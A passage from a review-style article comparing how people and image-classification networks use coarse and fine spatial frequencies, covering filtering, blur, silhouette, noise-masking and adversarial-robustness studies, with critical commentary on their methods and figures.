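3. Give cutoffs in both cycles per image and cycles per degree. One cycle per degree meant 39 cycles across a picture 39 degrees wide, but would mean only 3 across a picture 3 degrees wide.
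4. Fix the viewing time in advance and, if possible, use two durations. People who saw an altered cat only briefly tended to make the same mistake as the networks.
5. Give people and networks the same image files and the same possible answers. Restricting the labels raised the networks' average shape share from 16% to 40%.
6. Choose the images and cutoffs without favouring either side. The drop in recognition for machines went from 0.14 on crops selected for people to 0.99 on crops selected by a network.
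7. Test networks with different designs and training images. Training on stylised images raised a ResNet-50's shape share from 22% to 81%, and a deeper network solved the same-different problems that had defeated smaller ones.
8. Report accuracy for each condition, including unfiltered images, as well as any ratio. A shape share of 80% can come from a network that recognises very little.
9. Measure how much information each filter removes before comparing the losses. The texture filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.
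10. State whether the test measures preference or reliance. A network can follow texture in every conflict image and still recognise the objects without it.

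## How people and networks classify filtered scenes and objects

People can tell a kitchen from a beach after a glimpse. The usual explanation is that they take in a scene's coarse structure first and its detail afterwards, so a network that depends on fine detail would differ from people in what it uses first. However, people seem to use fine detail early for some kinds of scene, and they can classify pictures from fine detail alone in cases where several standard networks fail.

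### The order in which people use frequencies

In 1994, Schyns and Oliva tested the coarse-to-fine idea with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one scene with the high frequencies of another, such as the blurred shapes of a motorway and the fine outlines of a city. Both scenes appear for the same length of time, so the scene a viewer reports shows which frequencies they relied on. People tended to rely on the coarse scene after a very brief look and the fine one after a longer look. In related experiments, researchers showed coarse and fine versions of the same scene in succession, and people responded faster or more accurately when the coarse version came first.

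Wiesmann, Caplette and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible time course of spatial frequency use during scene categorization*, point out that these designs usually compare only two orders and sample two to six moments. They would miss a person who used coarse structure, then detail, then coarse structure again. Laboratories also define "low" and "high" frequencies differently. The upper limit for "low" has ranged from 1.1 to 4 cycles per degree, and the lower limit for "high" from 3.3 to 6. A grating at 3.5 cycles per degree could count as low in one study, count as high in another and be left out of a third.

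Wiesmann and colleagues avoided fixed bands by revealing frequencies at random:

1. Take a greyscale scene 256 pixels wide, which spans about 6 degrees on the screen, and compute its Fourier transform.
2. Choose random combinations of a frequency and a moment in time.
3. Show a video of 40 frames, lasting 333 milliseconds, in which the chosen frequencies fade in and out at the chosen moments.
4. Ask the viewer for the category of the scene.
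5. After hundreds of trials, add up the combinations from the correct answers and subtract those from the wrong answers.
6. Repeat the sum 1,000 times with the answers shuffled, to find out how large a total chance alone would produce.

Thirty people did each of three tasks, with these results.

| Task | Frequencies linked to correct answers |
|---|---|
| Office, bathroom, kitchen or bedroom | Relatively high |
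| Mountain, forest, coast or field | High early in the video, low later |
| Indoor or outdoor | Low early, then higher, then low again |

Only the start of the indoor-or-outdoor task looks like the coarse-to-fine account. The outdoor task shows the opposite order, plausibly because foliage, grass and water have distinctive fine textures, though the experiment did not test this.

People also needed more information to classify rooms than landscapes. The program adjusted the number of revealed combinations to keep each person about 75% correct, and this number averaged 180 for indoor scenes and 121 for outdoor ones. This fits the earlier finding that rooms have similar spectra, whereas coasts and forests have very different ones.

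The results only partly contradict the coarse-to-fine account. "Early" here refers to when a frequency appeared in the video, and the brain may have used it later. Wiesmann and colleagues distinguish the speed at which nerve pathways carry coarse and fine information, which physiology limits, from the choice of what to attend to, which can change with the task. Coarse information may well reach the brain's visual areas first even when fine detail is more useful to the viewer.

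The networks in most of these comparisons receive every frequency at once, so they have no direct counterpart to the order in which people use frequencies. Researchers can still compare which frequencies are enough for people and for networks to classify the same pictures.

### Animals and vehicles through a filter

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, an influential early study from 2018, compared people with three networks, already a few years old, on twelve kinds of distortion. The networks did about as well as people on undistorted photographs, but people were more robust to nearly all the distortions. People and networks also made less similar errors as the distortion grew stronger. These results are now partly out of date, since Wolff and colleagues note that the best recent models outperform people on some distortions.

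To look more closely at frequency and phase, De Cesarei and colleagues collected 576 colour pictures of animals or vehicles in natural settings and gave them the same brightness and contrast. They then made low-pass, high-pass and phase-scrambled versions. For the scrambled versions, they mixed each picture's phases with those of random noise and left its amplitude spectrum unchanged.

Fourteen people saw each picture once, in one version, for 800 milliseconds and then chose "animal" or "vehicle". The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, all pretrained on ImageNet. De Cesarei and colleagues gave each network new final layers and trained it further on 3,130 unfiltered animal and vehicle pictures, ten times with different starting weights. They tested people on four strengths of each kind of degradation and the networks on fifteen, including the same four.

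The filters were very gradual. The quoted cutoff is the frequency at which a filter removes gratings completely, and the low-pass filter started to weaken them three octaves below that. A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 11 cycles per image therefore left only gratings below about 1.4 cycles per image at full strength. The high-pass filter did the reverse, leaving only gratings more than three octaves above its cutoff at full strength. After filtering, the researchers stretched each picture to the full brightness range, which made faint detail visible but did not equalise RMS contrast.

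For each viewer and filter, the researchers fitted a curve to accuracy and found the level that gave 80% correct answers, where guessing gives 50%. The published thresholds for the two filters are on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Converted to cycles per image, they are as follows.

| | Low-pass cutoff | High-pass cutoff | Share of random phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 65 | 58% |
| DenseNet-201 | 18 | 13 | 43% |
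| ResNet-50 | 20 | 11 | 42% |
| VGG-16 | 21 | 14 | 37% |
| AlexNet | 35 | 11 | 34% |

A lower number is better in the low-pass column, and a higher number is better in the other two. People did better than every network on all three. On low-pass pictures, three of the networks needed a cutoff 0.7 to 1 octave higher than people did, and AlexNet needed one 1.7 octaves higher. On high-pass pictures, the networks' cutoffs were 2.2 to 2.6 octaves lower than people's. People could still sort most of the pictures with everything below 65 cycles per image removed, whereas the networks needed frequencies down to about 11 to 14 cycles per image.

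These networks did worse than people when images lacked fine detail, and far worse when they lacked coarse structure. This doesn't fit well with the idea that networks simply rely on fine detail and people on coarse shape. Depth made little difference to the high-pass result, since networks with 8 and 201 layers had similar thresholds.

The long viewing time probably helped people, perhaps most on the high-pass pictures. The pictures were almost 15 degrees wide, and the eye resolves fine detail only near the point of gaze. In 800 milliseconds, a person can collect detail from several parts of a picture. People can see coarse structure across the whole picture without moving their eyes, so the extra time adds less. Repeating the experiment with a shorter exposure would show how much of the high-pass gap depends on viewing time.

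### Agreement on individual pictures

Two viewers with the same accuracy may still fail on different pictures. De Cesarei and colleagues therefore counted how often a person and a network gave the same answer, and compared this with the agreement expected from their accuracies alone:

$$A_{\text{exp}}=p_h\,p_c+(1-p_h)(1-p_c)$$

Here p_h is the person's accuracy and p_c is the network's. If the person is right 90% of the time and the network 60%, they should both be right on 54% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 58%. If they agree on 64%, the ratio of observed to expected agreement is 1.10.

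On the two most degraded levels of low-pass and phase-scrambled pictures, all four networks agreed with people more than expected. The same blurry pictures therefore tended to be hard for both people and networks. (The paper's discussion contradicts its results by referring to the two least degraded levels of phase scrambling instead.) On high-pass pictures with a cutoff of 60 cycles per image, all four networks agreed with people less than expected.

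A simple bias in the answers could push agreement below chance, even without opposite strategies. Suppose a network labels every high-pass picture a vehicle, and people are right on 95% of animals and 85% of vehicles. The network's accuracy is 50%, so expected agreement is 50%. People answer "vehicle" for 5% of the animals and 85% of the vehicles, so they agree with the network on only 45% of the pictures. The ratio of observed to expected agreement is 0.90, even though the network is not using the picture. Separate results for animals and vehicles would show whether there was such a bias.

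### Flattening the spectrum

De Cesarei and colleagues thought the high-pass deficit might come from the 1/f shape of natural spectra. Because coarse gratings are much stronger than fine ones, neighbouring pixels are usually similar and much of the information in a photograph is redundant. The eye seems to compensate with retinal cells that become more sensitive as spatial frequency rises, so the signal that reaches the brain has a flatter spectrum than the scene. Engineers call this whitening, after white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies.

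The simplest form of whitening multiplies each amplitude by its frequency. A grating at 4 cycles per image is normally about 8 times as strong as one at 32 cycles, so multiplying them by 4 and 32 makes them about equal. De Cesarei and colleagues used a function that also rises with frequency but avoids amplifying high-frequency noise. They whitened the pictures used for further training and for testing.

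The networks became much better at classifying high-pass pictures. The cutoff at which they were 80% correct rose from 11–14 cycles per image to 36–38 for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, and from 11 to 22 for AlexNet. The first three networks were then less than an octave from people. The below-chance agreement also disappeared.

The paper's claim that the deficit disappeared is too strong, because even the upper confidence limits for the networks' thresholds were below the lower limit for people. Whitening mostly moved the networks' weakness to another part of the spectrum, making them worse on low-pass pictures. DenseNet-201 needed a cutoff of 24 cycles instead of 18, and AlexNet needed 83 instead of 35. Results on phase-scrambled pictures hardly changed. On a standardised scale that combines all three tests, the average gap between people and networks fell only from 37.3 to 31.1, because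 the high-pass part fell from 22.7 to 9.5 but the low-pass part rose from 7.8 to 13.9.

It is also unclear whether whitening worked because it imitates the eye. Whitened and high-pass photographs both have strong fine detail and weak coarse structure, so further training on whitened pictures may simply have made high-pass pictures more familiar. Mixing ordinary high-pass pictures into the training set, without any whitening, would test this. People never saw the whitened pictures, so the second comparison uses different images for people and networks. That is reasonable if the eye whitens the originals, but it means that the better performance of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the most severely high-passed pictures does not show they have overtaken people.

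### When training includes blur

Training networks on blurred images tests the effect of exposure more directly. Yoshihara and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of sharp and blurred images, and these networks came close to people's performance across a wide range of blur. Networks that received blurred images only at the start of training gained little.

A likely reason is that training keeps adjusting the weights. Once all the images are sharp, the loss no longer rewards the network for recognising blurred ones, so any rule based on fine detail that lowers the loss can displace what the network learned before. The same thing happened to the VGG-16 that recognised objects well until further training made it depend on a single pixel.

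Infants also begin with blurry vision, and Wolff and colleagues cite studies that report benefits from introducing higher frequencies gradually. These results need not conflict, because a schedule that adds sharp images but keeps some blurred ones still ends as a mixture. Adults still see blur too, so a mixture is probably closer to human experience than a brief blurry period followed by only sharp photographs.

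An ordinary network's failure on blurred objects therefore reflects its training set more than any limit on what its design can learn. But the networks trained on the mixture that included blurred images still did much worse than people on images with only fine detail, which is also where De Cesarei and colleagues found the largest gap.

### Blurring the images only at test time

Wolff and colleagues left the training alone and blurred only the test images. They used model-vs-human, a benchmark of 17 experiments in which people had viewed each image for 200 milliseconds and chosen one of 16 categories. Their main measure was error consistency, which uses the same expected agreement as before:

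$$\kappa=\frac{A_{\text{obs}}-A_{\text{exp}}}{1-A_{\text{exp}}}$$

Agreement now means that both are right or both are wrong. κ is 0 if they agree no more than their accuracies imply, and 1 if they agree on every image.

In 2023, Jaini and colleagues reported that Imagen, a text-to-image generator that researchers had adapted to classify images, made the most human-like errors of any model up to then. They considered its generative training a possible cause. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues followed up by similarly removing fine detail from the input to an OpenCLIP vision transformer, which is not generative.

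| | κ with people | Shape share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

Blurring closed more than half the gap in κ between OpenCLIP and people. It also raised κ for almost all the other models tested, including ResNets and several vision transformers, though too much blur lowered it again. A vision transformer with 22 billion weights had a κ of only 0.26 on unfiltered images, so size alone had not produced this kind of agreement.

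The change looks smaller when counted in images. If the whole benchmark were a single test with the average accuracies in the table, the unfiltered model and a person would both be right or both be wrong on about 73% of images. The blurred model and a person would agree in this way on about 75%, and two people on 77%. Much of this agreement arises because people and models are all right on most images.

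κ also depends on accuracy. A model that makes no errors has none to share with people, and its κ approaches 0. Blurring brought OpenCLIP's accuracy down to exactly the human average, which makes a high κ easier to reach. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model with 78% accuracy could in principle have a κ of about 0.84 with a person at 72%, far above 0.28. Still, a high-pass filter that also cost 6 points would be a useful control. If it left κ unchanged or lowered it, the frequencies removed would matter more than the loss of accuracy.

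The learned filter provides some of this evidence. Wolff and colleagues had an algorithm adjust the strength of every frequency to match people's pattern of right and wrong answers, which produced a low-pass filter. However, they fitted it to the same images they used for the final score, and its 12,544 adjustable values outnumbered those images. They discouraged overfitting by making the filter smooth and sparse, but its κ of 0.38 is probably slightly too high. They also chose the best blur by its score on the benchmark.

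A filter based on human contrast sensitivity avoids this problem. Contrast sensitivity measures how faint a grating can be before people stop seeing it, and earlier experiments had measured it at different frequencies and speeds. Wolff and colleagues used the sensitivity curve for a 200-millisecond exposure as a filter, without fitting it to the answers in the benchmark, and κ reached 0.365. They argue that blurring works because it gives the model roughly the image available to a person's visual system during a brief look.

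This account applies to small pictures seen briefly. The benchmark pictures were 3 degrees wide, so a blur that halves contrast at 17 cycles per image halves it at just under 6 cycles per degree. De Cesarei and colleagues' viewers were 80% correct when everything below about 5.6 cycles per degree was removed. They could therefore use much of the detail that the best blur weakens or removes, although they had four times as long to look, only two possible answers, and pictures stretched to full contrast. A blur that makes a model's errors more like people's on one benchmark is not evidence that people generally ignore fine detail.

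The result for Imagen is suggestive for a similar reason. Shrinking the images alone raised κ in OpenCLIP, but this does not establish what caused Imagen's score. Testing a generative classifier at full resolution would address that question more directly.

Blurring images at test time did better on κ than training on blurred images. Wolff and colleagues report that the networks Jang and Tong trained on blurred images had κ values well below 0.2, a modest improvement on ordinary training. Those networks were different and much smaller models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the blur was applied. The difference is plausible, though, because training on blur teaches a network to recognise blurred images, while blurring at test time removes evidence that people couldn't use either.

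Shape share rises from 0.60 to 0.96 because blur removes much of the texture from a cue-conflict image, leaving less texture for the model to rely on. The model has not acquired a better representation of shape, and it can still misclassify pictures that contain only shape.

### Silhouettes and isolated texture

A black silhouette keeps the outline of an object and removes everything inside it. Unlike a blurred photograph, it has a sharp boundary, which contains high frequencies as well as low ones. A network could recognise the object from the overall outline or from small pieces of the boundary, such as an ear or a paw.

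Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, tried to separate these possibilities using animal silhouettes and altered versions that kept the local features of the outline but disrupted their arrangement. The alterations impaired recognition in people but not in the networks, which suggests that the networks relied on the local features.

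In September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues published a much broader comparison in *iScience*, using 240 manipulated images to test people and more than 200 networks that differed in design and training. According to Deutschlandfunk (2026), the images included plain silhouettes, patches of texture such as fur without an outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object, which preserved its internal details but destroyed its usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) quotes He's conclusion that current models are not entirely human-like despite training on enormous numbers of photographs taken by people.

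Models trained on both images and text did better overall than conventional image classifiers, with success rates clearly closer to those of humans, according to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone. The news reports give no accuracy figures, so the size of the remaining gap with humans is uncertain.

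In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them, but most of the networks could not, and labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes. Deutschlandfunk and dpa-AFX both describe this as a failure to recognise the shape, but the label "crossword puzzle" makes some sense for a picture that contains a regular grid of marks. A network that must give one answer may detect some evidence of the cat but more of the grid.

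Blurring the same pictures would help to show whether the fine pattern overrides the outline. If the crosses are 8 pixels apart in a picture 224 pixels wide, the pattern repeats 28 times across the image, and the blur that worked best for Wolff and colleagues would leave about 15% of the pattern's contrast at that frequency. The cat would remain as a soft grey patch. If a network then classified the picture as a cat, it must have had usable information about the outline that the fine pattern had overridden. The networks also did worse than people on plain silhouettes, so blurring would probably not remove the whole gap.

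Other recent comparisons disagree about how far behind networks are. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. People named the shape correctly on 87% of trials and the texture on 56%, while five leading networks gave the shape on 35% and the texture on 27%. The networks' figures were bound to be lower because the experimenters told people which cue to name, while each network had to divide its answer between the two. But the networks' shape and texture answers together still came to about 61%, less than people's score for shape alone. The networks did worse than people on texture as well as shape.

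In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), however, recent vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and text, matched or exceeded people's accuracy in one experiment and outperformed convolutional networks. CoCa also reproduced the most common pattern of results among individual people. Image-text models resembled people most in the silhouette study too. The two studies are compatible, because a model can match people's overall accuracy across many kinds of image and still do worse than people when only the outline remains.

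## How wide a band of frequencies people and networks use

People can classify many photographs from coarse structure alone or from fine detail alone. To find out which frequencies people depend on when they have the whole image, vision scientists add noise to one narrow band of frequencies at a time. Noise lowers accuracy if it falls in a band the viewer depends on and has little effect elsewhere. Researchers call the range of frequencies in which noise disturbs recognition a channel.

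Critical-band masking is a technique from research on hearing. *The visual filter mediating letter identification* (Solomon and Pelli, 1994) applied it to vision and found that people use the same filter to identify letters as to detect gratings. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) then used it to compare people and networks on photographs.

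### Measuring a channel with noise

The 2023 experiment went as follows:

1. Take photographs 224 pixels wide from 16 ImageNet categories, convert them to grey and reduce their contrast to 20%. The low contrast leaves room to add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white.
2. Make random noise and filter it to a band one octave wide. The seven bands have their centres at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image.
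3. Add the noise to the photographs at four strengths, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16.
4. For each band, find the strength at which accuracy falls to 50%.
5. Turn that threshold into a sensitivity score. A band scores 4 if noise of 0.02 is enough, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08 and 1 for 0.16. It scores 0 if even the strongest noise leaves accuracy above 50%.
6. Fit a Gaussian curve to the seven scores:

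$$s(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here x is the band number, from 0 to 6, and each step is one octave. The channel is centred at the curve's peak, 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image, and its width is the curve's full width at half maximum, about 2.35σ octaves. For people, μ was 4.5 and σ was 0.42, so their channel was centred at about 40 cycles per image and was 1.00 octave wide.

### Fourteen people and 76 networks

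The 14 people took part online and had unlimited time to choose one of the 16 categories. The 76 networks, all from 2023 or earlier, included convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks trained to resist attacks. Subramanian and colleagues report that the networks' channels were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, which they summarise as two to four times the width of the human channel. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a channel about 4 octaves wide. Noise at coarser and finer scales therefore disturbed the networks but barely affected people.

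The estimate of 1.00 octave for the human width is uncertain because two scores largely determine it. The fitted curve peaks between the bands at 28 and 56 cycles per image, passes through a score of 2 at both, and is almost zero at the other five bands. A curve with a peak of 3 instead of 4 would pass through the same two scores and miss the neighbouring bands by less than a tenth of a step, but its width would be 1.3 octaves. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves.

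The scoring can also make a channel look wider because an observer is more sensitive to noise in general. Suppose a person scores 2 at 28 and 56 cycles and 0 at 14 and 112, where noise of 0.32 would bring accuracy down to 50%. Another observer tolerates only a quarter as much noise in every band, so all of this observer's scores are two steps higher, at 4 for 28 and 56 cycles and 2 for 14 and 112. The channel fitted to these higher scores is almost three octaves wide.

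This probably explains part of the difference between people and networks. At 28 and 56 cycles, the ResNet-50's fitted score is about 3.4, compared with 2 for people. Lowering all of the network's scores by about 1.4 would reduce its channel's width from 4 octaves to a little under 3. The channel would still be wider than the human one, but by less than in the published figures.

Noise-free accuracy matters less, although a network that scores 55% without noise needs only a little noise in any band to fall to 50%. Subramanian and colleagues excluded 12 networks that scored below 50% on the grey, low-contrast images. For some of the others, they also tried a threshold at half of each network's noise-free accuracy, and the channels were very similar.

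### What a narrow channel means

In masking experiments, people use a narrow band of frequencies to identify letters, but they can also use other frequencies. Oruc and Landy point out in *Letter identification*, a set of talk slides, that every band contains information that distinguishes letters, and that people use the bands about equally efficiently when they see each one separately.

The same puzzle arises with photographs. Viewers in De Cesarei and colleagues' study could still tell most animals from vehicles after a filter had removed everything below 65 cycles per image. If people can manage with only this fine detail, they should be able to ignore noise between 28 and 56 cycles per image and use the detail above it. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that filtering and masking give different results in people.

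The masking experiment used fainter pictures than the other experiment and offered 16 answers instead of two, and both differences could matter. At 20% contrast, the finest detail may have been too faint for people to switch to when noise covered the middle band. People may also have trouble seeing the finest noise. If a picture spanned 6 degrees of the viewer's visual field, noise at 112 cycles per image would have about 19 cycles per degree, which people see poorly. A network receives all of this noise at full strength. The human channel could therefore be narrow partly because of the eye and the display.

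The measured width depends on the method even for letters. *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification* reports average widths of 0.7 octaves without noise, 1.1 with white noise and 2.0 with filtered noise. The widths may differ because viewers switch to a cleaner band when they can, which spreads their apparent sensitivity over more frequencies.

The location of the human channel is also in doubt. A later brain-imaging study, *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, again masked grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs. It describes a human channel 1.5 octaves wide, typically centred at 14 cycles per image. That centre is 1.5 octaves lower than the 2023 estimate.

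Viewing distance is unlikely to explain such a large shift, at least if objects behave like letters. According to *Letter identification is not scale invariant!*, the channel's frequency grows only as the 2/3 power of the letter's stroke frequency. When a letter doubles in size on the retina, its stroke frequency halves in cycles per degree, but the channel's frequency falls only by a factor of 1.6, so the channel moves up by a third of an octave in cycles per letter. At that rate, a shift of 1.5 octaves would require pictures more than 20 times as large.

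### Links with shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also found that networks with narrower channels tended to have a larger shape share in the cue-conflict test. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape share between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. People fit the trend, with the narrowest channel and the largest shape share.

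But the networks with the strongest preference for shape were mostly vision transformers and scaled-up convolutional networks. These differ from the others in design, size or training, any of which could affect both the channel and the preference. So the correlation doesn't show that narrowing a network's channel would make it use shape.

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when an algorithm has made small changes to an image to fool it. Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, and report that robustness rose while the channel became wider. This is the opposite of what the human results might suggest, since people have a narrow channel and are robust to most such changes. Among adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness.

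The paper's supplement makes this trend less clear. The channel was 4.5 octaves wide without adversarial training, 3.9 octaves at two mild levels, and 4.9 and 6.4 octaves at two stronger ones. The supplement lists the three most heavily trained versions among the 12 excluded networks, but the main text reports one of them as having the widest channel. The link between width and robustness in these networks also disappeared under a weaker attack, which could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range instead of a tenth. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that this attack was too weak to reveal differences, since even slight adversarial training protected the networks against it.

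Subramanian and colleagues still propose that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Their results do not settle this, because nobody had narrowed a network's channel and measured the effect on its robustness.

### Comparison with an ideal observer

A wide channel could be an advantage if useful information is spread over many frequencies. A network that uses more frequencies will also be disturbed by noise at more of them. Comparing the network with people can't show whether its channel is too wide, because people may ignore information that would help.

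An ideal observer provides a better standard. Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995), in *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low pass filtered objects*, define it as an observer that uses all the available information to maximise performance. Efficiency then compares a real observer with the ideal one. By the usual definition, it is the squared ratio of the contrasts that each needs to reach the same accuracy:

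$$\eta=\left(\frac{c_{\text{ideal}}}{c_{\text{observer}}}\right)^2$$

An observer that needs twice the ideal observer's contrast has an efficiency of 1/4, or 25%.

Braje and colleagues found that people recognised silhouettes, but not line drawings, more efficiently than they detected them. In a computer simulation, this pattern could arise if the observer saw through a band-pass channel. A channel that discards information may therefore still favour features that help with recognition, such as contours.

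In a Vision Sciences Society conference abstract, *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) applied this standard to networks. They tested five ideal observers and 18 networks, each from a different family of designs, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The networks' channels averaged about two octaves wide. Noise disturbed the ideal observers most at the lowest frequencies, and its effect fell off as 1/f, so they had no such band in the middle of the spectrum.

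Peiris and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the full range of informative frequencies. The networks therefore missed useful coarse information, even if a wider channel lets them use more than people do. The abstract reports no human data, so it can't show whether networks gain accuracy from frequencies that people ignore.

The networks' efficiency in white noise was only about 0.00007, which by the definition above means they needed about 120 times as much contrast as the ideal observers. Networks are not always so inefficient. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, Reith and Wandell (2019) compared networks with an ideal observer on simple detection tasks and found optimal performance for some patterns.

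The abstract does not describe how the five ideal observers worked, but part of the large gap may depend on what information they had. An observer that holds copies of all 50,000 test photographs only has to identify which one is behind the noise, while a network has to classify photographs that were not in its training set. The ideal observers must have had some limit besides the added noise, since otherwise they could ignore a noisy octave and classify perfectly from the clean ones. The 1/f result may depend on that limit.

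The abstract describes its two-octave average as consistent with the 2023 results, but two octaves is below the low end of the range Subramanian and colleagues reported. The two experiments used different numbers of categories and different networks. The ratio between human and network channel widths will remain uncertain until someone tests the same networks with both procedures.

### Robust models and low frequencies

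A second account of robustness is based on which frequencies a model relies on, rather than how wide a band they cover. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* that models are more robust when they rely more on low frequencies.

They started with two networks that were also trained on recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. One was trained to match the similarities between mouse V1's responses to different pictures, and the other to predict activity in monkey V1. An attack on the mouse-guided network had to change pixels by an average of 3.1 grey levels out of 255 to force a chosen wrong answer, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary network. For the monkey-guided network, the figure was 2.6 compared with 1.9.

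Li and colleagues then tested the networks on hybrid images, which combined the coarse structure of a picture from one category with the fine detail of a picture from another. They raised the cutoff frequency between the two until the network was equally likely to report either category. When this reversal frequency is low, a little coarse structure is enough to outweigh the fine detail. On 32-pixel images, it was about 8.4 cycles per image for the ordinary network and 5.9 for the mouse-guided one. Guiding the network with monkey data had a smaller effect.

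The difference between the animals makes sense, because V1 cells prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree in mice and about 2.4 in monkeys. Using the size of the pictures the animals saw, Li and colleagues convert these preferences to 2.7 and 16.3 cycles per image. Mouse data should therefore push a network further towards coarse structure than monkey data would.

Other robust networks, trained without any brain data, showed the same preference. Seven networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 and two trained to handle common corruptions, such as noise and fog, all had lower reversal frequencies than ordinary networks. Similarly, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* reports that units in robust models have frequency preferences closer to those of neurons in monkey V1.

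This is compatible with the wide channels that Subramanian and colleagues found. A network that becomes more sensitive to coarse structure but stays sensitive to some fine detail has a wider channel and a stronger preference for low frequencies. The two tests also measure different things, since hybrid images test preference and masking tests sensitivity to noise.

To test the idea directly, Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet18, and the network became more robust. However, the blur works partly by weakening the attack before it reaches the network, which would happen whatever features the network had learned. They chose a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. In a 32-pixel picture, this reduces a grating at 8 cycles per image to about 6% of its strength, so an attack at that frequency would have to be about 16 times as strong to change the blurred image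 by the same amount.

Too much blur also reduced accuracy on corrupted images. The account worked less well on ImageNet, where two adversarially trained networks did worse than an ordinary one on corrupted images even though their reversal frequencies were lower. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two networks' low accuracy on clean images, and suggest that some robust features of larger images may not be low-frequency.

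### Training networks towards a band

Shao, Ren and colleagues tested both accounts by changing the frequencies that networks rely on (*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, May 2026). They first examined seven networks trained to make their internal representations more like brain scans of people viewing photographs, with a different visual area used for each network. The networks that used later areas were more robust.

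Shao and colleagues attacked each network and measured the spectrum of the changes that fooled it, to see which frequencies it relied on. Robust networks were more vulnerable both in the 2023 human channel (28 to 56 cycles per image) and below 3.5 cycles per image. Across ten networks, including three controls, the rank correlation between robustness and vulnerability was 0.98 in the human channel, 0.87 at the lowest frequencies and −0.81 in the highest octave. These results are consistent with either account, or both.

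Shao and colleagues then trained new ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet categories. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside a chosen band and left all amplitudes unchanged. In those images, only the chosen band reliably showed where edges were, which encouraged the networks to use it. They trained five networks per condition and tested them on unscrambled images under attack.

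| Phases left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel only | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Low frequencies only (three versions) | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except the lowest frequencies | Lower by a larger amount |

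The attack spectra confirmed that the first three kinds of training had shifted the networks towards the intended bands. The first row shows a loss, despite the correlation of 0.98. It should show a gain if brain-guided networks are robust because they rely on the human channel.

The evidence against the low-frequency account is weaker, because training towards low frequencies sometimes improved robustness a little. But this training shifted the networks towards low frequencies much more than brain guidance had, and improved robustness less. If the shift were the main cause of the gain from brain guidance, a larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, reports no gain from either band. It used filtering and added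 noise, while the modest gains in the full paper came from phase scrambling.

The new networks also remained unlike the brain in how they represented images. Shao and colleagues compared which pictures produced similar activity in each network with which did so in three visual areas of one person's brain. Most of the new networks matched the brain about as well as an ordinary network did. One low-frequency version matched slightly better in two areas, but much less closely than the brain-guided networks did.

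These results make it more likely that brain-guided training changes something else about a network, which in turn changes its frequency preferences. Shao and colleagues suggest that the important change is in how the network arranges images internally. If the network groups pictures of each category tightly and keeps the groups far apart, a small change to a picture is less likely to move it into the wrong group. Such a network would rely more on features that are stable within a category, and some of these may happen to lie in the human channel or at low frequencies.

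One weakness in the case against the human channel is that scrambling everything outside that band also scrambles the lowest frequencies, and the last row of the table shows that losing those is particularly harmful. The loss in the first row may therefore have come from training the network to rely less on coarse structure, not from training it to rely more on the human channel. The combined training only partly addresses this, because the altered images that kept the human channel intact still had scrambled low frequencies.

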